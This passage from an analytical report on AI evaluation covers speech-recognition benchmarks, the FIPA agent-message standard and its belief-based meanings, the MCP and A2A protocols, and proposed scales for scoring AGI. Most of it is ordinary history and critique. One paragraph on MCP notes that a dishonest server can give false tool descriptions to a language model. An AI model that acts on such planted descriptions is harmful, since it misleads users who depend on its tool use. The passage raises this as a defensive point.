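A more basic weakness is that the word error rate gives every word the same weight. Leaving out "not" counts as one error, just as leaving out "the" does, although it can reverse the meaning of an order. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, NIST's own account of its tests, describes a 1998 experiment that measured how much transcription errors mattered for one use, searching transcripts for news stories. On a scale from 0 to 1, one team's search engine scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508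 with a speech recogniser's transcripts. Search quality generally declined only slowly as word errors increased, and errors in names mattered most. The word error rate was therefore an imperfect guide to a transcript's usefulness, but researchers could compare it with a separate measure of usefulness.

### Falling error rates and harder tasks

The best results in October 1987 had an error rate of about 6.5%, according to Pallett's representative figures. Systems working without a grammar could do far worse, with a rate of about 155% at the bad end. Later systems worked on more natural speech, so their error rates were often higher although the technology had improved. The following figures are for leading systems:

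| Speech | Date | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read sentences from the naval task (Resource Management) | October 1987 | About 6.5% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | April 1995 | 43% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard-II) | Autumn 1997 | 35.1% |
| Business radio programmes (Marketplace) | 1995 | 27% |
| Radio and television news (Broadcast News) | 1997 | 16.2% |
| Radio and television news (Broadcast News) | 1998 | 13.5% |
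| Audiobooks, easier recordings (LibriSpeech) | 2026 | Under 2% |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings (LibriSpeech) | 2026 | Under 4% |

The telephone figures come from the speech research group ISIP, and the 2026 figures from Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), which describes LibriSpeech as effectively solved for the best systems. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports the fall from 16.2% to 13.5%, the clearest sign of progress in the table because the two tests used similar material a year apart. Comparing the naval sentences with the telephone calls would wrongly suggest that speech recognition got worse.

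DARPA deliberately made the tasks harder. Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* describes how, after five years, DARPA replaced the naval sentences with material that included spontaneous speech and an unlimited vocabulary. The tests also began to measure speed. In 1998 the most accurate system took about 2,000 times the length of a recording to process it. The best system in a separate, faster category took about 10 times the length and still had an error rate of only 16.1%.

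Since 2017 several developers have claimed that their speech recognition systems are nearly as accurate as people with normal hearing. *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps*, a study of apps for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, notes that the Switchboard calls have little noise or echo and that many LibriSpeech recordings have had noise removed. A low error rate on either is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would work in a noisy restaurant. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about systems with impressive scores that do badly in other uses. Construct validity is thus a problem even for transcription, but researchers can reduce the problem by recording people in restaurants.

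### How methods spread

BBN's 1987 speech recogniser used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the product of a sequence of hidden states, such as the successive sounds in a word. The model learns from examples how likely each state is to follow another and what each state tends to sound like. The recogniser then searches for the words that best explain the recording.

Many linguists disliked this approach because they knew that a simple chain of states could not represent the grammar of a natural language. Some called it "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's system. Huang, Baker and Reddy reply that the model is only an approximation, and that using it does not require assuming that language works this way. The approach could therefore win the competition even if its critics were right about language.

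CMU soon had its own successful hidden Markov system, Sphinx. It was the first system to recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary from speakers it had not been trained on. By 1998, IBM, a French national laboratory and Cambridge University had systems so close in accuracy that NIST found no statistically significant difference between them. Researchers could also build on free software from some of the competitors, including CMU's Sphinx and Cambridge's HTK.

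The rules helped methods spread. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributed the naval recordings with the standard scoring program and sample transcripts from BBN's and CMU's systems, so newcomers could check their scoring before entering. The linguist Mark Liberman recalls that one colleague compared the tests to "being in first grade again", but that researchers who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. He also recalls that some groups took part without DARPA funding.

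It's hard to say how much of this the tests caused. James Baker had already used a hidden Markov model in a system at CMU in the 1970s, so the competition did not introduce the idea there. Huang, Baker and Reddy credit later progress mostly to statistical learning, supported by faster computers and much more data. But the common recordings were an important source of that data, and DARPA might not have paid for them without the tests.

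Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, later spread through speech recognition. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft showed that a neural network could replace one component of a hidden Markov system without changing the rest, so other groups could adopt deep learning without giving up decades of work.

### Koch and Peterson's account

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also let researchers across AI work without an agreed theory. From the 1950s to the mid-1980s, the field's leaders disagreed about what intelligence was and how to judge theories of it. Newell and Herbert Simon imitated human thinking, John McCarthy relied on logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules. Each school could dismiss the others' results. With benchmarks, a system with a record score deserved attention whatever theory its designers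 held, and people from statistics and engineering could join the field without choosing a school.

In Koch and Peterson's view, the field's reliance on shared tests later led to an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone pursued larger deep learning models. If a record score is the surest way to publish, the safest plan is to take the current best method and improve it slightly. A method that needs less data or is easier to explain gets little credit. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, but tables of final scores have largely replaced them.

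Their evidence includes archives and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. They also counted publications on five approaches to AI among 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the growing field shrank. An earlier study by Koch and three colleagues, described in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), found that researchers working on the same kind of task increasingly used the same few datasets.

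These counts show that research became concentrated, but not that benchmarks were the reason. Researchers might have moved to deep learning simply because it worked better. Benchmarks alone are also an unlikely cause, because they were common for about 25 years before 2012 and several rival methods flourished alongside them. Koch and Peterson explain that peer review and mathematical theory still rewarded other qualities then, and that nobody had enough data or computing power for one method to dominate. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper that develops the same argument, puts more weight on mutual reinforcement. It argues that benchmarks rewarded deep learning's accuracy, while its opacity made it harder for researchers to judge by anything else.

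Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, describes benchmarks as a protection against fashion in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a familiar benchmark changed people's minds. The benchmark was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network called AlexNet won its 2012 competition by a wide margin with a design very similar to one from 1989, but far larger. Hidden Markov models had also been unpopular before they won. Shared tests can evidently help a neglected method gain acceptance if it can already score well, but they do much less for a method that would score poorly for ten years first.

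Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts many criticisms of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, including that they favour large companies. He still considers it undeniable that they have driven progress, but finds it less clear why they work scientifically. Koch and Peterson do not claim that the field would have done better without benchmarks. They consider it unanswerable whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge.

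### How far the lesson applies to AGI

Almost anyone who speaks English can check a transcript of an English sentence, even without a theory of speech. The remaining disputes, such as whether "San Diego" is one word, are minor enough for a committee to settle by convention. Shared tests were possible because people already largely agreed on what counts as a correct transcript.

General intelligence has no equivalent of the reference transcript. One system might do most office jobs but struggle to learn an unfamiliar game, while another might learn any game in minutes but be unable to do a job reliably. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so under its definition the first system is closer to AGI. Someone who thinks intelligence is mainly the ability to learn would choose the second. A committee that picked a scoring rule ranking one above the other would be taking a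 side in the dispute about what AGI is.

Test designers can avoid part of this difficulty by using questions with agreed answers, as in the ARC-AGI puzzles or tests adapted from human psychology. The marking is then reliable, but the test may still not measure general intelligence. NIST could compare word error rates with how well a search engine worked because everyone knew what the search engine was for. An AGI score would need a similar outside check, and people who disagree about the definition of AGI would probably disagree about the check too.

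Shared tests might help researchers build an AGI even if the tests can't show when one exists. Koch and Peterson think that AI came closer to the field's old goal of general intelligence by concentrating on commercial tasks. They write that passing the Turing test took "a market for artificial customer service agents, not a theory of a mind". If they are right, researchers can use separate benchmarks for translation, programming and other tasks with checkable results to coordinate useful work without agreeing on what AGI is.

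Much of the procedure would also work for tests of general systems. Testers can still keep questions secret, score every system with the same program and replace a test that has become too easy. Hardt notes that machine learning researchers stopped keeping their test sets secret and put them on the internet, where anyone can use them repeatedly. The position paper *Benchmarking Is Broken* calls for a return to stricter control through a single evaluation system with continually updated tests.

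Independent testing would be harder to restore. NIST did not enter a speech recogniser in its own competition, but the 1987 test was still not fully independent, because BBN wrote the sentences and then competed on them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that in today's AI research, the people who decide how to evaluate systems also build them and benefit from their use.

DARPA could impose common rules on speech researchers because it controlled the grants. Governments have much less influence over the companies building general AI systems. By Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

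## Agent communication languages: an early standard and the dispute over what its messages mean

In the mid-1990s a group of companies wanted a standard language in which software agents from different makers could exchange requests, offers and facts. An agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation with some independence. Unlike the systems compared in the speech recognition tests, these agents would have to deal with each other. The companies wanted to standardise what each message meant as well as its format, so they needed a theory of communication. The one they chose was still in dispute.

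### A quick start

The group called itself the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). In *A guided tour to FIPA*, its founder, Chiariglione (1997), dates the idea to December 1995. He thought that some agent technologies were mature, that they needed standards to be useful, and that MPEG, the group behind common formats for digital video, had shown how to standardise a generic technology. FIPA registered in Geneva in September 1996, with directors from the telecommunications laboratories CSELT and BT Labs and from IBM. It asked for proposals that October and had its first drafts by the end of January 1997.

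An earlier agent language, KQML, had split into dialects, so agents from different projects could not work together. FIPA meant to prevent this by formally defining every message type. It took much of its theory from France Télécom, whose ARTIMIS software handled telephone and internet services for human customers. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* recommended ARTIMIS partly because it had "a semantically well-defined theory of communication and cooperation". The theory assumed that agents would be sincere, which was reasonable for a program that helps callers find phone numbers, since it has no reason to lie.

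### The parts of a message

In its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) lists thirteen fields that a message can have. Only one is compulsory, the performative, which names the kind of act that the sender performs by sending the message. The idea comes from the philosophy of speech acts, according to which people do things by speaking, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". A hotel's agent might send a traveller's agent a message like this:

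| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | inform | The kind of act |
| Sender | The hotel's agent | Who performs the act |
| Receiver | The traveller's agent | Who should get the message |
| Content | Room 12 is free on Friday | What the act is about |
| Language | Prolog | The formal language of the content |
| Ontology | Hotel bookings | The vocabulary, including what "free" means |
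| Protocol | Query | The agreed sequence of messages |
| Conversation-id | hotel-0417 | Which exchange the message belongs to |

The other fields mostly help agents keep track of replies and deadlines. The format is easy to check, since any program can detect a missing performative.

### What "inform" requires

A second document, the *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines 22 acts, including request, refuse and propose. For "inform", FIPA (2002) gives two conditions that the sender must satisfy and one intended effect:

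Conditions: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Here i is the hotel's agent, j is the traveller's agent and φ is the statement that room 12 is free on Friday. Bᵢφ means that the hotel's agent believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that the traveller's agent believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that it thinks one of them more likely but is not sure. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The hotel's agent may therefore send the message only if it believes that the room is free and does not believe that the traveller's agent has a view on whether it is. The intended effect is that the traveller's agent comes to believe that the room is free.

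The hotel's agent doesn't have to find out what the traveller's agent believes. The second condition is there to separate "inform" from two similar acts:

| What the hotel's agent believes about the traveller's agent | Correct act |
|---|---|
| Nothing either way | Inform it that the room is free |
| It thinks the room is probably free | Confirm that the room is free |
| It thinks the room is taken, or probably taken | Disconfirm that the room is taken |
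| It already believes the room is free | None |

The traveller's agent may conclude from the message that the hotel's agent believes the room is free and wants it to believe the same. Whether it does believe this depends on how far it trusts the hotel's agent. Even the conclusion about what the hotel's agent believes and wants is safe only if senders are sincere. FIPA acknowledged that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but put such cases outside the scope of the standard.

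### Looking for a belief inside a program

An agent that used one of these acts had to follow its definition. But the only act that every agent had to support was "not-understood", so in principle a program could comply with the library even if it could only report that it had not understood a message.

To check whether the hotel's agent used "inform" correctly, a tester can record the message and check its format, but also has to find out whether the agent believed the room was free. The agent may be a short program that found a 0 in the "occupied" column of a database. The tester could count the 0 as a belief, but another part of the program might hold an older copy of the database with a 1 in the same place. FIPA's document doesn't help the tester choose between the two values. It even allows an agent's goals and intentions to be implicit in the "programming assumptions of a simple Java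 or database agent".

Inspecting the room would not settle the question either. If the room is taken, the agent may have made an honest mistake, which the definition allows, or lied, which it forbids, and an inspector would find the same message and the same room in both cases. The second condition is even harder to check because it concerns what one agent believes about another's beliefs, although a program with no information about other agents' beliefs satisfies it automatically.

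Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, describes the general problem as determining whether a program that uses a language with defined meanings always respects those meanings. This was impossible for FIPA's language because researchers did not know how to attribute to programs the kind of beliefs and intentions that FIPA's definitions refer to.

Wooldridge then shows that a formal definition can refer to something inside a program and still be checkable. He replaces belief with knowledge, which he defines by the program's state, meaning its current position in the code and the contents of its memory. A program knows φ if φ is true in every situation in which the program would be in that same state. The rule for "inform" becomes

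doᵢ(inform φ) ⇒ Kᵢφ

or, in words, if agent i informs another agent of φ, then i knows φ. In a simplified version of his example, a program stores the number 5 as x, adds 1 repeatedly until x is greater than 6, and then informs another agent that x is greater than 6. By the time the program reaches the last step, x is always 7. The program therefore knows what it reports, and a logician can prove this from the code.

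But this changes the standard, because knowledge in this sense is never false. A hotel's agent that relied on an outdated record would break Wooldridge's rule through an honest mistake that FIPA's definition permits. Wooldridge's definition makes clear what a tester should look for, but the tester needs the program's code to find it, and a hotel may not want to show that code to its competitors.

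### Defining messages by public commitments

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects to FIPA's approach because agents with different designs have no beliefs and intentions that outsiders can determine in a uniform way. He and others proposed to define messages by their social effects instead, especially the commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition, and something that the debtor must bring about if the condition is met. If the hotel's agent offers the room for €80, the offer creates

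C(hotel, traveller, traveller pays €80, traveller gets room 12 on Friday)

Once the traveller pays, the hotel owes the room. If the traveller arrives on Friday and the hotel has given the room to someone else, it has broken its commitment. Anyone with the messages, the payment record and the hotel register can confirm this without knowing what the hotel's program believed or intended.

By 2011 much of the small field of agent communication had come to share this view. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers, including Singh, agreed that FIPA's definitions did not suit open systems, in which independently built agents interact, and that a replacement should use social concepts. Several of them had developed such replacements, so they were not neutral judges of FIPA.

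They disagreed about how much commitments could explain. Frank Dignum argued that commitments only moved the problem, because nobody had defined how they affect an agent's behaviour. Amit Chopra replied that no such definition was needed, because a commitment provides a way to judge whether an agent has complied, and what the agent does next, or what happens to it if it fails, is a separate matter. This is a good answer for offers and promises, but "inform" is more difficult because it is not obvious what an agent commits itself to by stating a fact. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis compared a statement to the remark that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, which expresses an expectation but does not put anyone under an obligation.

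Timing also causes problems, because if the traveller's acceptance and the hotel's withdrawal of the offer cross in transit, the two sides may have different records of whether a commitment exists. A message's public meaning can also differ between communities. Singh points out that a price quote on a stock market may report the last trade, while a quote in a shop is usually a firm offer. He therefore gave up on a single general language and suggested that each community define its own messages, with a common procedure for adding and changing them.

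In about 2001 FIPA invited proposals for defining the meaning of messages in terms of publicly accessible facts instead of mental states. Jones, who submitted one, and Artikis recall that some key people in FIPA were enthusiastic but that the organisation did not follow up. In December 2002 it made the definitions based on beliefs a standard.

### What the standard achieved

The best defence of FIPA is that its standard worked in practice. Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, counts between ten and twenty toolkits for building FIPA agents, and his 2003 internet survey found 80 projects that reported using the specifications. In 1999 and 2001 developers tested whether agents built with three toolkits, JADE, FIPA-OS and ZEUS, could work together, and the core functions needed only minor changes. A European project later connected nearly 150 separate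 agent systems to a shared test network. Poslad had worked on FIPA-OS himself, but other people could observe these results. He argues that developers care less about formal proof of conformance than about whether a system performs as expected.

However, these systems mostly worked without the theory of meaning. Poslad reports that most developers chose not to implement the formal definitions and relied on an informal understanding of each message in its context. JADE, the most successful of the open toolkits, did not implement them either. An optional extension later did. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes one of its basic checks, which stops an agent from sending an "inform" message whose content is an action instead of a statement. The check is useful, but it can't show whether the agent believes the statement.

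In practice, developers used the message format together with FIPA's interaction protocols, which are fixed sequences of messages. In one of them, the contract net, an agent calls for proposals to do a job, other agents bid or decline, and the first agent accepts one or more bids and rejects the rest. Anyone with a log of the messages can check whether the agents kept to the sequence. FIPA advised developers that using its definitions of meaning without such a protocol was "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

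Practical use also exposed mistakes in the parts of the standard that developers relied on, and FIPA corrected several of them. In the early versions, the service that delivered messages was itself an agent, so every delivery took at least two messages, including one to request the delivery. FIPA later made it an ordinary service. FIPA had also required a single transport method, which caused trouble with firewalls and wireless networks, so it changed the specifications to allow several. Developers complained that agents could not tell what had happened when another agent did not reply, so FIPA added a field for reply deadlines. The formal definitions of meaning were not corrected through use in the same way, because most programs ignore them and a mistake in one rarely makes a program fail.

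### Why FIPA faded

FIPA joined IEEE in June 2005 as its eleventh standards committee, according to the Università di Bologna's *Standardisation Activity*. Two years later it still had working groups on web services, mobile agents and communication with people, but Poslad thought widespread use of multi-agent systems was still some time away. FIPA's language never became a general standard for commercial software. When a participant on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list mentioned FIPA in January 2026, Chopra (2026) replied that it was "not a viable approach for building interoperable agents".

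The untestable definitions are one possible explanation, but there is also a commercial one. In 2007 Poslad counted ten to twenty major initiatives for connecting distributed systems, including the web services standards, and wrote that the mainstream ones had far more resources and often a clearer business purpose. Demand was also weak. A European roadmap from 2004 did not expect fully open systems of agents until about 2009, so a company that adopted FIPA's language early would have had few outside agents to communicate with.

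The commercial explanation probably accounts for more of the decline. Developers could easily ignore the formal definitions, and they did, so the definitions alone are unlikely to have driven many of them away. But the definitions were also FIPA's main advantage over its rivals, because they were supposed to let agents built by strangers deal with each other flexibly, without agreeing on every exchange in advance. Without them, FIPA offered mainly formats and message sequences, which better-funded groups were also developing. Most of the rival business standards in 2007 specified syntax but little about meaning, so their success is consistent with the view that formats are easier to standardise early than meaning is.

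### Agent interfaces since 2024

Language models revived the demand for agent standards. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data. A hotel could set up an MCP server that names a tool for booking rooms, describes it in ordinary language and lists the inputs it needs, such as a date. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents from different companies. An A2A agent publishes a "card" listing its skills, and other agents can send it tasks and receive updates such as "working", "completed" or "failed". Both companies passed their protocols to the Linux Foundation in 2025, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

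Neither protocol defines a message by what an agent believes. A2A treats agents as opaque so that they can work together without revealing their memory, plans or tools. A tester can therefore check whether a message has the right format, or whether a server responds correctly to a request, without inspecting the program's internals.

The formal standards bodies are moving more slowly. The IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* lists P3394, an interface standard for language-model agents, among its main standards and projects. IEEE approved work on P3709 in September 2025, and the project was still active in May 2026, with no published standard. IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes its subject only as a technical framework for agents and their commercial use. The International Telecommunication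 Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is studying platforms for developing, releasing and managing agents. ITU's *Framework and requirements for AI agents platform* (2025) gives a target date of 2027 and names seven supporters, all Chinese, including Alibaba, three telecommunications companies and a government ministry.

The new protocols avoid FIPA's problem with conformance because they don't refer to mental states, but they leave much of the meaning to ordinary language. Two hotels' "cancel booking" tools can both conform to MCP even if one refunds the guest and the other keeps the deposit. Unlike FIPA's agents, a language model can often work out the difference from the tools' descriptions, but it may misunderstand a vague description, and a dishonest server can supply a false one. Under MCP's specification, developers should not trust a server's claims about how its tools behave, such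 as a claim that a tool only reads data, unless they trust the server.

A2A also does not cover promises. If an airline's agent reports through A2A that it has "completed" a booking and the passenger finds no seat at the airport, the log proves that the agent sent the report. The protocol does not settle whether the report committed the airline to anything, or who owes the passenger a refund. Airlines and travel companies could agree on rules for such commitments in their own industry, as Singh suggested, without first agreeing on whether the agent believed it had booked the seat.

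## Scoring general intelligence with human cognitive abilities

An A2A card can list an agent's skills, but it doesn't show how broadly capable the agent is. Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and a separate group led from the Center for AI Safety have tried to standardise the measurement of general intelligence. Both groups compare a system's abilities with people's, so their proposals require a definition of AGI and valid tests, but not a theory of how intelligence works.

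### Levels modelled on self-driving cars

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare its English essays only with those of adults fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

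| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
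| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

A system's general rating depends on how well it performs at most tasks. Morris and colleagues thought the chatbots of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but rated them Emerging overall because they were at that level on most other tasks.

"Levels of AGI" bases its scale on six principles drawn from nine earlier definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious. It should cover both the range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. It should include thinking and learning but not physical work. A system should qualify once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it, because laws or public opposition might keep a capable system out of use. The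 test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life. The definition should also mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

The last principle comes from the levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 to 5 published by the engineers' association SAE International. Morris and colleagues credit that scale with making discussions of policy and progress clearer. Jack Clark (2023) had similar hopes for the new scale, writing in *Import AI 348* that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy, "we can just point people to this".

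A chatbot's level is harder to establish than a car's. The driving levels describe how a car and its driver share the work, such as whether the driver must keep watching the road, and an engineer can largely determine this from the car's design. Finding out whether a chatbot is Competent requires testing it against skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, but Morris and colleagues proposed no such test. They left open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite gaps in their abilities.

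The 2023 levels are therefore closer to a terminology standard than to a test. Two laboratories can agree on what "Competent AGI" means and still disagree about whether a model has reached it. It is easier to show that a model has not reached it, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the model can't.

### Ten abilities worth 10% each

In October 2025, 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed a list of ten abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, presents this as an advance on the 2023 levels because it replaces a vague "wide range" of tasks with named abilities.

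The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from a century of mental testing. They gave many tests to many people and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who quickly find the rule in a row of shapes are usually also good at continuing a number series, the two tests may draw on the same ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

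Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, is one of the 33 authors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an earlier list of his with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the physical abilities and rearranged the rest into ten. They gave each ability the same weight to reward breadth, and published these scores for two OpenAI models:

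| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
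| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. The ten points for reasoning, for example, consist of four for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adapting.

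Both models scored zero on memory storage because neither could permanently retain what it learned from its conversations. Developers partly compensate by putting a whole project's documents into the context window, the text that a model can process at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to mask a weakness, and argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

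There seems to be no official scoring of any model from 2026, so the existing scores don't show how newer models would perform. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared that November, used the 2025 figures.

People have nevertheless used the total to measure how close AI is to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took it to mean that AI was already about halfway there. In a later note on the essay, Khoja, who had worked on the framework, repeated his forecast of a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. But 57% is a share of the available points, which may not match the share of the work done. The ten points for memory storage, where two generations of models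 made no progress, could be much harder to win than the last point for general knowledge.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let whoever does the testing choose the questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to inflate its score by training on a known set of questions, but it also makes the score harder to reproduce. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different totals, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Unlike the speech recognition teams of the 1980s, these graders do not all use the same test material, so a company that announces an AGI score of 80% may have used easier questions than a rival that announces 75%.

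### Two systems with the same score

Suppose system A gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on long-term memory storage, while system B gets 90% on all ten. Both score 90% overall. System A could pass a calculus exam, but someone would have to explain its job to it again every morning. System B would make mistakes in all ten areas but could learn from them.

Which system scores higher depends on the weights. System B scores 90% under any weighting because it scores the same on every ability. System A scores 100% minus the weight of memory storage, so it scores 80% if memory storage counts for 20% and 95% if it counts for 5%. At 95%, A reaches the threshold in Khoja's forecast, while B does not.

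| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90% | 90% |
| Memory storage worth 20%, the rest equal | 80% | 90% |
| Memory storage worth 5%, the rest equal | 95% | 90% |
| At least 80% on every ability | Fails | Passes |
| The lowest ability is the score | 0% | 90% |

Neither system is an AGI by the published definition, which requires 100%. But nobody could use that threshold strictly, because almost no adult would get full marks either. Khoja's use of 95% shows how quickly people move to a lower one. With that threshold and equal weights, a system could get half marks on one ability and still qualify.

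Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a system much like A, say that it would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", and concede that the total can mislead and that other weightings could be reasonable. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. This is good advice, but a law or contract that depends on whether a system is AGI needs a yes or no, so somebody still has to decide which combinations of scores qualify as AGI.

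*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a stricter scale. A system has to reach a threshold in every family of abilities before it moves up a level, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. A's skill at calculus therefore could not make up for its lack of memory.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle way and applies it to the published scores. He replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean:

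M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and for very negative values the result is close to the lowest score. Fourati calculates the mean for every p between −1 and 1 and averages the results. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total. By the same method, system A would get about 38% and system B would keep its 90%.

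Fourati's figures are less exact than they look. When p is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. To avoid this, he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives System A a geometric mean of 25%. If he had used a hundredth of full marks instead, the result would be 63%, which is 38 points higher. No tester could tell a system with a millionth of a human memory from one with a hundredth.

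He also argues that his scores match the models' results on difficult reasoning benchmarks more closely than the plain averages do. This is weak evidence because he makes the comparison for only two models and uses a different benchmark for each.

Requiring a minimum score on all ten abilities is too strict. A deaf adult would fail most tests of auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The designers therefore need to decide which abilities are essential. Memory storage seems a better candidate than hearing because learning supports many other abilities, but that is a view about how minds work. The weights then depend on a theory of mechanism, which the framework was supposed to do without.

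The score also depends on how finely the designers divide the abilities. McGrew's earlier list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept storage and retrieval together and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61% instead of 57%, and its lowest ability score would have been 20%, for memory, rather than zero.

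Choosing which abilities to leave out can affect the score even more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from the CHC theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability, meaning perceiving and moving in the physical world. A chatbot with perfect marks on everything else would score 50%. Both groups can cite the same well-tested theory because it describes how human abilities are organised, but not how to weight them in a definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions, criticises the CHC approach on the grounds that the list of abilities comes from a fixed source outside its users' control, but they can still adjust the weights, how the tests are adapted and how the results are combined.

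### Google DeepMind's profiles and the missing tests

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with a framework that has no total score. Burnell and colleagues thought earlier efforts, including the CHC score, left out parts of human thinking and lacked solid comparisons with real people. The framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). Two other faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

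Burnell and colleagues' list only partly overlaps with the CHC list. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list and measure it separately, because it also depends on hardware and network connections.

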